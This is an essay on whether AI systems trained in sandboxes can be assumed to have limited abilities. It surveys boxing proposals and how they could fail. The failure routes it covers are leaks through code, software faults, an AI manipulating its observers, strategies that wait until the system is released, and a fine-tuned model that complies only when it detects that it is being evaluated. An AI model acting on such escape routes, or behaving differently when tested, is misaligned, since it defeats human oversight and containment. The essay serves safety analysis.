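# Can an AI trained in a sandbox be assumed to have limited abilities?

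## How an AI can have abilities nobody designed

Developers build most current AI systems by training them, rather than by writing out the steps for translating a sentence or playing a game. Training adjusts a system until it does well on some measure, and developers then run the system to find out what it can do. Some of this training and testing happens in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with restricted links to the outside, which older writing on AI safety calls a "box". A system trained entirely in a sandbox has received only the inputs that its makers chose. Whether this limits its abilities depends partly on where those abilities come from.

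### Written programs and trained ones

People write every rule in a conventional program, though it may contain errors and will produce results nobody worked out beforehand. A payroll program, for example, multiplies hours by a rate and adds a supplement above forty hours. If the total rises one week, the programmer can point to the line responsible.

The people who build a trained system choose its architecture (the general form of the calculation and the number of adjustable values, called parameters), the data or environment that supplies its inputs, and a score. A large language model, a system that produces text, typically has billions of parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. A search process starts from random values and repeatedly changes them in ways that improve the score. A programmer wrote the rule for making these changes, but nobody wrote the final values, which determine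 what the system does.

*Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) sets out an argument for danger that starts from how AI systems are made. Developers repeatedly modify random systems in the direction of desired behaviour, so they do not understand the mechanisms that the systems end up using, and technology of that kind is more likely to have consequences nobody wanted. The paper also lists the objection that drug developers, too, work largely by trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms. This is a fair reply to the claim that the situation is unprecedented, but it does not dispute the premise about training. Drug developers also run trials to find out what a compound does, rather than inferring that it is weak because they do not understand it.

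### Three search processes

Language models are trained by gradient descent on text. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its *loss* is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 for that token, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower it, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The loss measures only next-token prediction, but the text contains sums, chess games and French, and a calculation that helps with sums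 will lower the loss wherever sums occur. A model can therefore become better at arithmetic without anyone having scored it on arithmetic.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment and receives rewards. The training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to increase the total reward it can expect over an episode, making actions that tended to precede high reward more probable. Nobody has to supply examples of the right action, so the system can learn actions that no person demonstrated. Alan Turing (1950) described the principle and had taught one such machine "a few things", though by a method he thought too unorthodox to count as a success. He also noted that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives from the teacher cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments given. This limit applies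 only to what the teacher conveys, and a system in a rich environment also receives information from everything it observes there.

To evolve programs by mutation and selection, an experimenter starts with a population of them, runs and scores each one, discards the poor ones, copies the better ones with random alterations, and repeats the cycle. No gradient indicates which alterations would help, so harmful ones are removed only when the programs carrying them score poorly. Turing compared this process to his own scheme for teaching a machine, in which the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected teaching to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it.

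People often say that a modern AI "evolved" its abilities. The word is literally accurate for a population of mutating programs, but it is an analogy for gradient descent and reinforcement learning, which usually adjust one set of parameters in a calculated direction, with no inheritance and no population to select from. The analogy holds in that the score constrains behaviour but leaves the mechanism open. Turing called learning a search for a form of behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought that a very large number of forms would probably do so. Two systems with the same score may therefore work differently inside, and may behave differently on a problem that the score never covered.

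### Sandboxes, capability and elicitation

The word "sandbox" has a narrow and a wide use. In computer security, *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out, a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's permissions and its access to resources. AI researchers also apply the word to simulators, virtual copies of physical equipment and supervised trials. Singh and colleagues object that these environments impose different boundaries and so support different conclusions. A simulator determines which world the system encounters, but it does not by itself prevent the computer running it from reaching the internet. Conversely, engineers can train a language model on a large part of what the internet contains and then confine it to a machine with no network connection. People who assume that sandboxed systems are weak combine the two uses, picturing a small training world that the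 system cannot get out of. *Containment* means the measures that keep a system's effects inside its sandbox.

*Capability*, or ability, means what a system can do under stated conditions of time, computing power, tools and number of attempts. Suppose a system solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. It will probably fail if given one try, but with fifty tries and some way to recognise a correct answer, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, without any change to its parameters. *Elicitation* is the work of bringing out what a system can do, through prompting, tools, further training or repeated attempts. A tester who elicits badly will underestimate the system's ability.

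### Limits on knowledge, skill and effect

Developers might train an AI system only on a simulated building game. The game has gravity, blocks of various weights, ground and a river. Each turn, the system places one block, and its reward depends on how tall a tower stands or how much load a bridge carries. The game contains no text or people, and the computer has no network connection.

A *knowledge limit* is a bound on the facts about the outside world that a system holds or can infer. The building system has no facts about Paris, passwords or the people who run it. It has a lot of information about simulated gravity, some of which is also true outside the simulation. The definition includes inference because a training world can contain clues to facts that are absent from it. For example, if the game rounds every position to a fixed number of digits, the rounding is a clue that the world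 runs on a digital machine, though this system may not be able to infer anything from it.

A *skill limit* is a bound on the problems the system could solve if someone gave it every fact it needed. To build a bridge that stands, it may have learned to plan several placements ahead or to trade strength against weight. We cannot tell from the description of the game whether those methods would carry over to a railway scheduling problem that an engineer restated as an arrangement of blocks, or whether they work only with these blocks and this river.

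An *effect limit* is a bound on what the system can change outside the sandbox, whatever its knowledge and skill. The building system can only place simulated blocks. A far more able system in the same position would be limited to the same action, unless a software flaw let an odd placement do something else. This limit depends mostly on the system's surroundings, and people can remove it quickly. If the developers connect the system to a real crane, the effect limit is gone even though the system's parameters have not changed. The system can also affect the outside world through people who read its output, since an engineer may build the bridge it designed. Singh and colleagues' formal description of a sandbox has a term for residual risk, which includes what crosses the boundary despite the controls.

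Writers often confuse two senses of the word *emergent*, and the building game illustrates both. An ability may be emergent because nobody trained for it directly. The game rewards height and load, so if the system learns to count its remaining blocks, counting is emergent in this sense even if it improved slowly over months. An ability may also be called emergent because it appears abruptly as training or model size grows. Bridge-building, which the game does reward, would be emergent in this second sense if bridges almost always fell in one week's saved copy of the system and almost always stood in the next. An ability can be emergent in one sense without the other. Someone who reads only the score may therefore be surprised by an untargeted ability, and tracking the score over time may not prepare them for an abrupt one.

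### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The argument over whether a machine can exceed what people put into it is older than electronic computers. In her notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, Ada Lovelace wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She thought people had to know the series of operations, but that the engine could then use them to solve a formula nobody had ever worked out.

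Turing answered Lovelace in 1950. He granted that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to think such machines could learn, but said this did not show that they couldn't. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital machine that does learn. He also answered the related claim that machines never surprise anyone, saying that they often surprised him. He attributed that claim to the fallacy of assuming that a mind presented with a fact immediately grasps all its consequences.

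Turing went further when he discussed learning machines, disputing the premise that people know the method. In ordinary computing, he wrote, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, which makes Lovelace's maxim look strange. The teacher may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

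In the same paper, Turing described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answers to untried numbers. Observing a program's outputs can therefore fail to show how it will respond to new inputs, even when the program is tiny. It is less clear how far this applies to trained systems, because Turing presumably wrote his program to be unpredictable, while training usually favours behaviour with some regularity.

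Turing conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments. Nine years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel reported from an experiment that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The computer started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter in a game, with their signs and relative weights unspecified.

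The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he used checkers programs of this kind to dispute the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from that belief, that a machine must always remain open to human correction. The programs compared records of won and lost games, changed the weights they gave to various factors, and came to beat their programmers. He thought they had therefore escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. He accepted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but thought they might do so long after it had finished its task. Design still limited the programs, which he described as clumsy in the end game because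 most of them followed one strategy from the opening to the last few pieces.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September, restating the belief that Wiener had attacked. In the abridged passage in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", barring the occasional malfunction. He argues that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer specified. He held this view for decades. In draft comments from March 1981, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified, although he expected computers to enter many domains that Wiener had thought closed to them.

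Samuel and Wiener agreed about what the checkers programs did but disagreed about what counts as putting something into a program. Samuel had put in the rules, the direction and the list of factors, so in his sense the finished play was a consequence of his instructions. But he had not put in the weights, and he could not have supplied the skill, because he did not have it. His sense of the phrase may well be right about whose purposes a program serves, but it doesn't help predict how well the program will play. Wiener's evidence is also limited, because a checkers program that beats its author is still confined to checkers, and its wins don't show what it could do with anything else.

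### The question

Suppose people know a system's architecture, training environment and score, and know that it was trained entirely inside a sandbox. Can they conclude, before testing it, that its knowledge, skill or possible effects stay below some stated level, such as the level at which their containment would fail?

One view is that the sandbox limits an AI's abilities because a system can learn only what its training world contains and rewards. Proposals to raise AI systems in simulated worlds rest on this hope. Another view is that nobody should assume a limit, because a search that optimises a score can produce general methods that its makers neither intended nor noticed, and these may work far beyond the training world. A third is that limits exist and people can measure them by testing the system and its saved copies during training, and by leaving a margin for abilities the tests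 miss.

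## The case that a sandbox limits what an AI can become

The people who have defended this view in most detail want to raise AI systems in simulated worlds with no internet, little or no human writing and, in some versions, no hint that anything exists outside. Most of them expect such systems to become very intelligent, but think people could still study the systems safely, because a mind can work only with the information it receives, and the people who build the simulated world control that information.

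### Chalmers's leakproof world

At the Singularity Summit in October 2009, the philosopher David Chalmers compared four routes to a "singularity", an intelligence explosion in which machines repeatedly design more intelligent machines. Wood (2009), who was in the audience, reported in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* that Chalmers thought direct programming really hard and learning still hard, and did not think that brain emulation (copying a brain in software) could be extended to higher levels of intelligence. He favoured simulated evolution ("where my money is"), and argued that evolving AI inside a virtual world was also the safest route if the world was "leakproof". His four rules were to create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (ways out from the inside, after the film *The Matrix*), allow no external input, and go slowly. People would watch the simulation, but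 its inhabitants would see no sign of how people reacted, and so could not learn to manipulate them.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called a leakproof simulated world an unattainable ideal. If no information leaves the world, its makers cannot observe it, and it is useless to them. If they do observe it, some information gets out and affects them. They can also let the system out. A system that knew about them and could communicate might promise to cure diseases in return for access to the outside, and one with human texts to study could work out how to influence its observers without any conversation. The makers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in, but they cannot do this completely, because they designed the world and its inhabitants can draw inferences from the design. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence (an AI as far above the cleverest human as that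 human is above a mouse) would almost certainly get out if it wanted to.

It is uncertain how far Chalmers had changed his mind. One commenter under Wood's report said that Chalmers's point in the talk had been pretty much that a perfectly sealed simulation would be pointless. In the 2010 paper, Chalmers wrote that "a moment's reflection" reveals the difficulty, and did not present it as a correction. But the proposal did become narrower. In the talk, as Wood described it, the whole intelligence explosion up to superintelligence could take place under control inside the simulation. In the paper, Chalmers recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when AI is at human level or somewhat above it and people can reasonably hope to watch it for a time without giving up control. He still thought this almost certainly safer than building AI with a physical body.

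Chalmers also became less enthusiastic about evolution. He wrote in 2010 that systems that had evolved by maximising their own reproduction were not especially likely to defer to humans. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to commentators, he treated the argument that evolution shows human-level AI is achievable as secondary to the argument from brain emulation. He was unsure how much complexity evolution had needed and whether humans were simply the product of extraordinary luck.

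Chalmers thought that many generations of improvement could in principle happen inside a closed simulated world, and he never claimed that closing it would keep its inhabitants' skill low. The limits he described come from the computer. A system cannot use more computing power than the machine simulating its world has, and a detailed simulated physics would use up much of that power. Designers could save power by running the agents separately from a simple physics, as many virtual worlds already do. The inhabitants would then find no brains in their own bodies and would have trouble enhancing their own intelligence. These limits last only as long as the makers keep the hardware small and the agents' code out of reach, and Chalmers expected people to grant access to the code once they had judged a system safe.

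### Worlds without human knowledge

Jacob Cannell (2010) made a related proposal in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. He wanted to raise a community of AIs, loosely modelled on the human brain, that would rationally believe they were human. They would not try to escape, because they would have no reason to think they were in a prison. Operators could pause or rewind the world and listen to each AI's inner monologue. Readers objected that people always fail to keep something cleverer than themselves in a box. Cannell replied that the problem is different when the captive does not know that its captors exist. If information enters the simulated world only during construction, and afterwards only flows out, the captive may not have enough information to discover that it is in a box.

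He developed the idea in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment" (*Blog post review*, 2022). A simbox is a simulation sandbox for testing the intelligence and altruism of AI designs. The agents are generally born and die in a low-technology world, with no words for computation or simulation and with senses tuned to the simulated physics. Magic takes the place of technology. Agents can work out its rules as people worked out engineering, and can eventually reach the magical equivalent of nuclear weapons. The testers then see what the agents do with their power.

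Cannell also made the boldest claim in this literature, that a real agent's capability is in practice "completely constrained by its training data". In his supporting thought experiment, Einstein or von Neumann is raised in a village around 400 BCE and might at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but more likely a farmer. This is good evidence that people achieve little without the knowledge earlier generations built up. It is weaker evidence about skill, because the villager would have the same brain and could presumably have learned modern physics from a teacher. Cannell seems to accept this. He would test designs more than individual agents, and he says the exact physics of a simbox matters little because intelligence "transcends physics". If that is right, a design that masters magic in a simbox would probably master engineering too, which is why the test would be worth running. The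 limit he describes therefore applies to an individual agent while it remains ignorant, not to its design.

In *Boxing an AI?*, LessWrong user tailcalled (2015) suggested connecting an AI to a game without telling it that anything else exists. The game would be much simpler than our world and radically different from it, since an imitation of our world would be unconvincing. Another user proposed Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. The AI would be a pattern in the grid, run on a computer with limited processing power, and nobody would interact with it. If the AI began to improve itself, the extra computation would slow the whole grid for outside observers, giving them time to switch it off. The AI wouldn't notice, because its own thinking would slow by the same amount.

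Several readers objected that a clever system would think of the possibility that it lived in a simulation, just as people have. In reply to one of them, tailcalled agreed that the AI would consider the hypothesis, but asked where it would find evidence if the game's rules were simple and had no exceptions. Another reader compared the designers to three-year-olds trying to hide something from an adult, with no way of knowing whether a trick that fooled them would fool someone much cleverer. In response, tailcalled said the designers would have at least some clues, because they know the mathematics of ideal belief-updating and can roughly estimate how complex a theory the AI would have to find and how much information they have given it.

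### The information argument

Information theory can make this estimate more exact. Let W stand for the facts about the outside world, D for the training data and M for the trained model. The *mutual information* I(W;M), measured in bits, is the amount by which examining M reduces uncertainty about W on average. It is zero if M has no statistical connection with W.

The argument assumes that W can reach M only through D. In symbols, I(W;M|D) = 0, which means that to someone who already has the data, the model offers no further information about W. There are two ways to divide up the information that D and M jointly carry about W:

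I(W;D,M) = I(W;D) + I(W;M|D) = I(W;M) + I(W;D|M)

By the assumption, the term I(W;M|D) is zero. Rearranging gives I(W;M) = I(W;D) − I(W;D|M). Mutual information is never negative, so

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D).

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. It holds for every training method and any amount of computing power, however intelligent the resulting model is. Training can lose information about W or reveal facts that nobody had noticed in the data, but it cannot add information about W that the data did not contain.

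Suppose the developers of the building game protect their computer with a password of 40 random bits, and nothing in the game depends on it. Then I(password;D) = 0, so I(password;M) = 0. The trained system has the same chance as an untrained one of guessing the password on the first attempt, which is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

More play does not help either. The game produces its data from its own program, the system's moves and a stream of random numbers. If the random numbers have no connection with the outside world, a billion turns contain no more information about it than the programs that generated them. Suppose the game and the training program together compress to 10 kilobytes. The model can then hold at most 80,000 bits of information about the outside world, roughly as much as three or four pages of English text. Some of that information may be useful. For example,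 the system can learn the strength of the Earth's gravity if the developers copied it into the game. But the defenders are right that designers can impose a knowledge limit and, in a simple case, calculate it.

A limit on a system's information about W does not establish a limit on its skill. The rules of checkers determine the best move in every position, so a player who knows them needs no further facts, only a great deal of calculation. Samuel's program came to outplay him through games that gave it almost no new information about the world outside checkers. Similarly, the building system could learn to search through long sequences of placements and drop the hopeless ones early, while its information about W stayed under 80,000 bits. Only experiments can show whether systems learn widely useful methods in small worlds. If they do, an engineer could supply the missing facts by typing in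 a railway timetable. The calculation for the building game would then no longer apply, because facts would have reached the system by a second route.

### Leaks through code and design

In practice, information about W never reaches M through the data alone. Developers also use what they know about the outside world to choose the architecture, the score and the hardware, and to decide which training runs to stop and which systems to keep. This is why the figure of 80,000 bits had to include the training program. The corrected inequality is I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D,C), where C stands for everything else that shapes the model, including code, hardware and the developers' decisions. The inequality still holds, but the bound is larger and much harder to estimate.

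The simulation's rules are part of the difficulty, as with the rounded positions in the building game. In the discussion of Cannell's 2010 post, a critic argued that only a world grown from a very simple starting point could pass as undesigned, and that any shortcuts to save computation would leave traces. Cannell replied that people's eyes lack the resolution to see such approximations in good computer graphics, and that agents whose vision had developed inside the simulation would be even easier to fool. This is plausible for agents that rely on their eyes, but less so for agents that build instruments.

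Attempts to hide one clue can create another. Readers of the 2015 thread suggested that an AI might infer that it is in a box from its limited computing resources. In reply, tailcalled proposed making processors in the game out of a scarce material, so that nobody inside could build more than the real computer could handle. Another user pointed out that a limit on the processing power of a whole universe is evidence that the universe is a box. Tailcalled admitted that this was a good point, though its strength depends on what the AI expects an unsimulated universe to be like.

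Operators are another source of leaks. A commenter under Wood's report warned that a virtual world able to grow an AI would need constant data input and meddling, and that software has often detected whether it was running on a virtual machine. Cannell relied on information entering only once, but his own plans include a lot of meddling. He wanted operators to send dreams, rearrange small details of reality and occasionally control characters. The 2022 version allows human avatars to help guide the agents' early training. All of these inputs come from people who know the outside world, and they arrive long after the virtual world is built.

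Software faults may matter more than philosophical clues. A fault in the simulation provides information about the real computer, and an agent can discover the fault by trying unusual actions, even if it has no concept of a computer. Designers can search for such faults but cannot expect to rule them all out, because no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do.

The defenders' best answer is that a small leak would not be enough. The user tailcalled argued that even an AI with evidence of an outside world would not know enough about people to manipulate them, and another user said that an AI in the Game of Life would have no information to act on even if it knew it was in a box. This seems right about persuasion, which requires detailed knowledge of human psychology. But Chalmers thought that a superintelligence might still devise ways out that relied only on the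 possibility of various designers. The inequality limits only what a system knows, so it does not rule out such attempts. With so little information, though, most would presumably fail, and observers might notice them.

None of this protects people from a large language model trained on much of the internet. I(W;D) is enormous for such a model, so the inequality allows the model to contain a great deal of information about its makers. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a later case for building a simbox, calls such training unsafe because it teaches a system about human weaknesses and about what happens to systems that fail safety tests. Developers can therefore use the knowledge limit only if they give up most existing training data.

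### Isolation and usefulness

If developers give up that data, the simulated world may be too poor to teach an AI anything useful. A commenter on Cannell's 2010 post said that a cure for cancer developed in a world unlike ours would probably not work here. People would have to test and modify every result, and lose the speed that made the AIs attractive.

Cannell's first plan was vulnerable to this objection because he wanted the inhabitants to research faster computers and uploading (transferring human minds into software) for people outside. He considered making AI harder to invent in their world by making brains seem more powerful and computers less so, but admitted that going too far would make the AIs less useful. As a compromise, he suggested that one community study brains in a world where computers lagged far behind, and a separate community study computers in a world where brains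 were far more powerful.

By 2022 Cannell wanted to use the simulation to test the agents' design, so the inhabitants' inventions no longer had to work in our world. If an agent offered little benefit for its risk, only a few bits of information, such as its score, would leave the simbox, or none at all. Developers would improve their design through repeated simulated runs, then train it once more outside the box. If perfecting the design took N training runs anyway, the simbox would ideally raise the total only to N + 1, and Cannell expects the simulation itself to need little compute compared with the agents inside it. This is a good reply to the complaint about useless inventions. But the deployed system comes from the unboxed run, where the knowledge limit no longer holds, so its safety depends on whether the altruism that testers saw in the simbox reappears in a system that knows far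 more.

A reader made a similar objection to tailcalled, saying that the values people most want an AI to have, such as serving humans, hardly make sense in a universe without humans. In reply, tailcalled said that a game could still show whether the AI works at all, whether it tampers with its own reward signal and whether its goals stay stable when it modifies itself. Factorio, a game about building factories, would test its planning and logistics. Tests of morality would depend on how the AI recognised people, and might use animals or simple computer-controlled characters instead. Another reader insisted that an AI meant to solve real problems must learn about the real world, including human behaviour. In response, tailcalled conceded that the idea would fail if developers built in enough real-world information, and saw this as a reason to build in as little as possible.

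It is hard to train an agent to read, reason and follow orders while building in very little knowledge. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* would exclude computers, programming, existing religious texts and fiction about people who create worlds. To make up for the loss, paid writers would work with language models to produce a large body of text set inside the simbox, and three other people would check each piece for mistakes. Cannell's simplest version is a text adventure in which agents type commands and a language model describes what happens next. In both cases, a model trained on human writing helps produce the data, so its choice of words and stories can reveal information about the outside world even without any mention of computers.

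The shorter case lists too little data as the first of seven ways the project could fail. It responds that better training methods will need less data, and that agents can gain unlimited experience by competing and cooperating with one another inside the simulation. This doesn't require importing facts about the outside world, so it is compatible with a strict knowledge limit. But the response works only if agents can become highly skilled in a closed world, so someone who relies on it cannot also assume that the closed world will keep the agents' skill low.

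## The case that no limit can be assumed

A closed world can keep an AI ignorant, because a model cannot hold more information about the outside than its data and design supplied. This does not necessarily limit the AI's skill. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) saw no strong reason to believe that human-level intelligence is an upper limit for machines. They examined Oracle AI, a system confined to acting on the world only by answering questions, and thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Confining a system to answers limits its effects on the world without reducing the skill that produces the answers.

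Some people go further and argue that nobody should assume a system has any limit before testing it. Their arguments are based on how training selects systems, how much a clever mind can infer, how hard it is to predict a better player, and a theorem about computer programs. These arguments are independent, and some support much stronger conclusions than others.

### Behaviour that training never scores

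In *Is keeping AI "in the box" during training enough?*, the LessWrong user tgb (2021) put the sceptical question well. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned from a fixed set of text, and during training it could only predict that text more or less accurately. If threats and deceit do not help a system during training, or are penalised, how could it use them after release, when it is running on the same parameters?

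Charlie Steiner answered that a system could follow a strategy that depends on whether it is in the sandbox. It might wait for an event that would take too much computing power to produce during training, such as someone reversing a well-known hash function (a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to undo). He expected developers to train systems to model the world, because such models help with anything from driving a car to running a government. A system that cares about the world, and knows it cannot affect it yet, may start planning for later.

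This did not persuade tgb, who pointed out that training penalises attempts to break out that happen during training and fail. Training should therefore produce systems that do not try, just as it weeds out text unrelated to the prompt. Steiner replied that a model of the world that helps inside the box might naturally generalise to plans for breaking out anyway. Human reasoning, for example, evolved because it helped hunter-gatherers reproduce, but people later used it to invent condoms.

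The objection holds for failed attempts but not for successful ones. Another user in the thread, jimrandomh, noted that some video games have memory faults that a player can exploit through the gamepad. If exploiting one raises the score, training will reinforce it. The objection also does not cover behaviour that never occurs in training, as Donald Hobson pointed out in answering tgb. The training procedure evaluates only actions taken during training, so it cannot distinguish an agent that always behaves from one that behaves until it gets out.

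Probability theory makes Hobson's point exact. Let A and B be two possible trained systems that behave identically in every situation that comes up in training, and let D be the complete record of that behaviour. Both systems would produce D with the same probability, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)] = P(A) / P(B).

Even a long record doesn't change the odds between A and B. Those odds depend on P(A) and P(B), the chances that this kind of training produces each system. Hobson called these the priors and thought they came from the structure of the agent and the training process. He guessed that a smart agent that understands its situation is simple for training to find, and that a random agent of this kind would probably not want what people want. He added that the question of which training processes have this problem "isn't really settled".

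Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a similar result about tests. A finite test covers a finite set of interactions, so passing it shows only that a system belongs to a class of systems that behave alike on that set. Systems in that class can differ elsewhere if their behaviour depends on any signal correlated with being under test. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, ordinary supervised fine-tuning was enough to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply when the prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation and diverge when a prompt with the same meaning lacked that sign. The experiment shows that such systems are possible, but it doesn't measure how often they arise by accident, because this split was trained in deliberately. Santos-Grueiro also notes that tests remain informative about behaviour under the tested conditions.

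Systems that behave identically in training can diverge later even if neither understands that it is in a sandbox. Suppose two systems place every block identically in the building game, and the developers then add a block heavier than any in training. One system may handle it well while the other's towers collapse. Santos-Grueiro groups this fragility with strategic behaviour because the two look the same during a test. They differ when it comes to predicting abilities, because a system that strategically waits until it is outside the sandbox must represent an outside world and recognise when it has reached it. A strict enough limit on its knowledge would prevent that. The agent that worries Hobson already understands its place in the world. His argument is therefore a good reason not to infer weakness from harmless behaviour in training, but it doesn't show that a particular training run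 has produced such an agent.

### Inference from little evidence

A knowledge limit might offer less protection than its size suggests. In *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when it has delivered 4,194,304 bits. People notice that the bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, with 32 bits in each, and come to suspect that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid shows the same objects slightly moved, and physicists use it to guess at the laws of motion. They have to make a major correction after the third grid, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

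The senders live in the universe that is simulating this one, and they think very slowly. Over the following ages, people work out the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid and talk their way onto the senders' internet. There they pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix the contents of some vials, which assemble into the first nanomachines. For the senders, all this takes three days from the first conversation.

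Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the most likely one. He grants that there is a theoretical limit. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit that is uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it. But he objects to people assuming that the bound on inference must be low just because it exists, since even the power output of a supernova is bounded.

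The arithmetic supports him on this. Twenty well-chosen bits can pick out one of 1,048,576 equally likely hypotheses, and the fundamental equations of physics are short. The building game could pass on at most 80,000 bits about the outside world, but that would leave room for a good deal of physics. Calculating such a ceiling therefore doesn't show that the system is ignorant of anything in particular.

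The story does not show, however, that a clever mind can escape a world that holds almost no evidence of its makers. The first grid alone contains 52 times as many bits as the building game's ceiling, and it depicts the senders' own world. An apple filmed by a webcam likewise falls according to the physics of the world the webcam is in, whereas a simulated block follows whatever rules the designers wrote, which may be nothing like the physics outside. The senders also try to teach the people in the story a word for "rock", and much later explain how to signal back. Without such help, knowing the physics would not have been enough to manipulate anyone, since very different minds could evolve under the same laws.

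Intelligence cannot replace a missing measurement, even in ordinary physics. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of pinball, where the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times (5¹²), so an error the width of an atom has become as large as the disks the ball is hitting. A more intelligent predictor with the same measurement would do no better at predicting the thirteenth bounce.

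A sandboxed system that had learned only invented rules could think up any number of hypotheses about its makers, but it would have hardly any evidence for choosing between them. It would also have to think on one finite computer, whereas the story has a civilisation of geniuses with ten years to study each picture. Yudkowsky's argument applies better to designers who let in a little real information and assume it is too little to matter.

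### Predicting a better player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, is named for Vinge's conclusion that extrapolation fails when writers try to imagine minds greater than their own.

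The entry makes the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they must have given up the ability to predict its every move. A reader of a companion entry, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, asked whether someone could predict the moves by working through all of the program's calculations on paper. A person could do this given enough centuries, but they would be running Deep Blue slowly, not learning its moves before running it.

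Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and could be more confident about the result of a game than about any single move in it. The Arbital entry illustrates the difference with an imaginary second player, RandomBlue. You give a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast for each turn is the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed and your prospects are worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The entry explicitly rejects the idea that people can't know anything about minds smarter than their own.

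A sandbox designer needs to forecast which outcomes can be ruled out, and hardly needs to predict individual moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. In noughts and crosses, people who know the basic strategies can force a draw against a perfect player, so no opponent can beat them, however intelligent.

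He adds the qualification that every game runs on a computer in the real world. If a program could switch transistors so that they worked as a radio, it would have options that aren't in the rules of the game. People may also lack the facts needed to recognise such an option. A person from the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house. To be sure of an effect limit, then, designers need a complete list of the routes from the program to the world, and they can't confirm that the list is complete by thinking about the routes they already know.

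This is a serious problem for anyone containing a system cleverer than they are. But the system's greater intelligence is a premise of the argument, so the argument cannot show that the system in the sandbox is cleverer. Surprising behaviour does not show this either, because, as Yudkowsky points out, a system less competent than a human can be hard to predict if it searches among possibilities that people find difficult to think about.

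### From the halting problem to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers what looks like a mathematical proof of the whole position. It builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If someone had such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave.

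The 2021 proof turns the question about stopping into a question about harm:

1. Suppose that there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, carries out some harmful act.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise harms nobody, because it never gets past the first stage.
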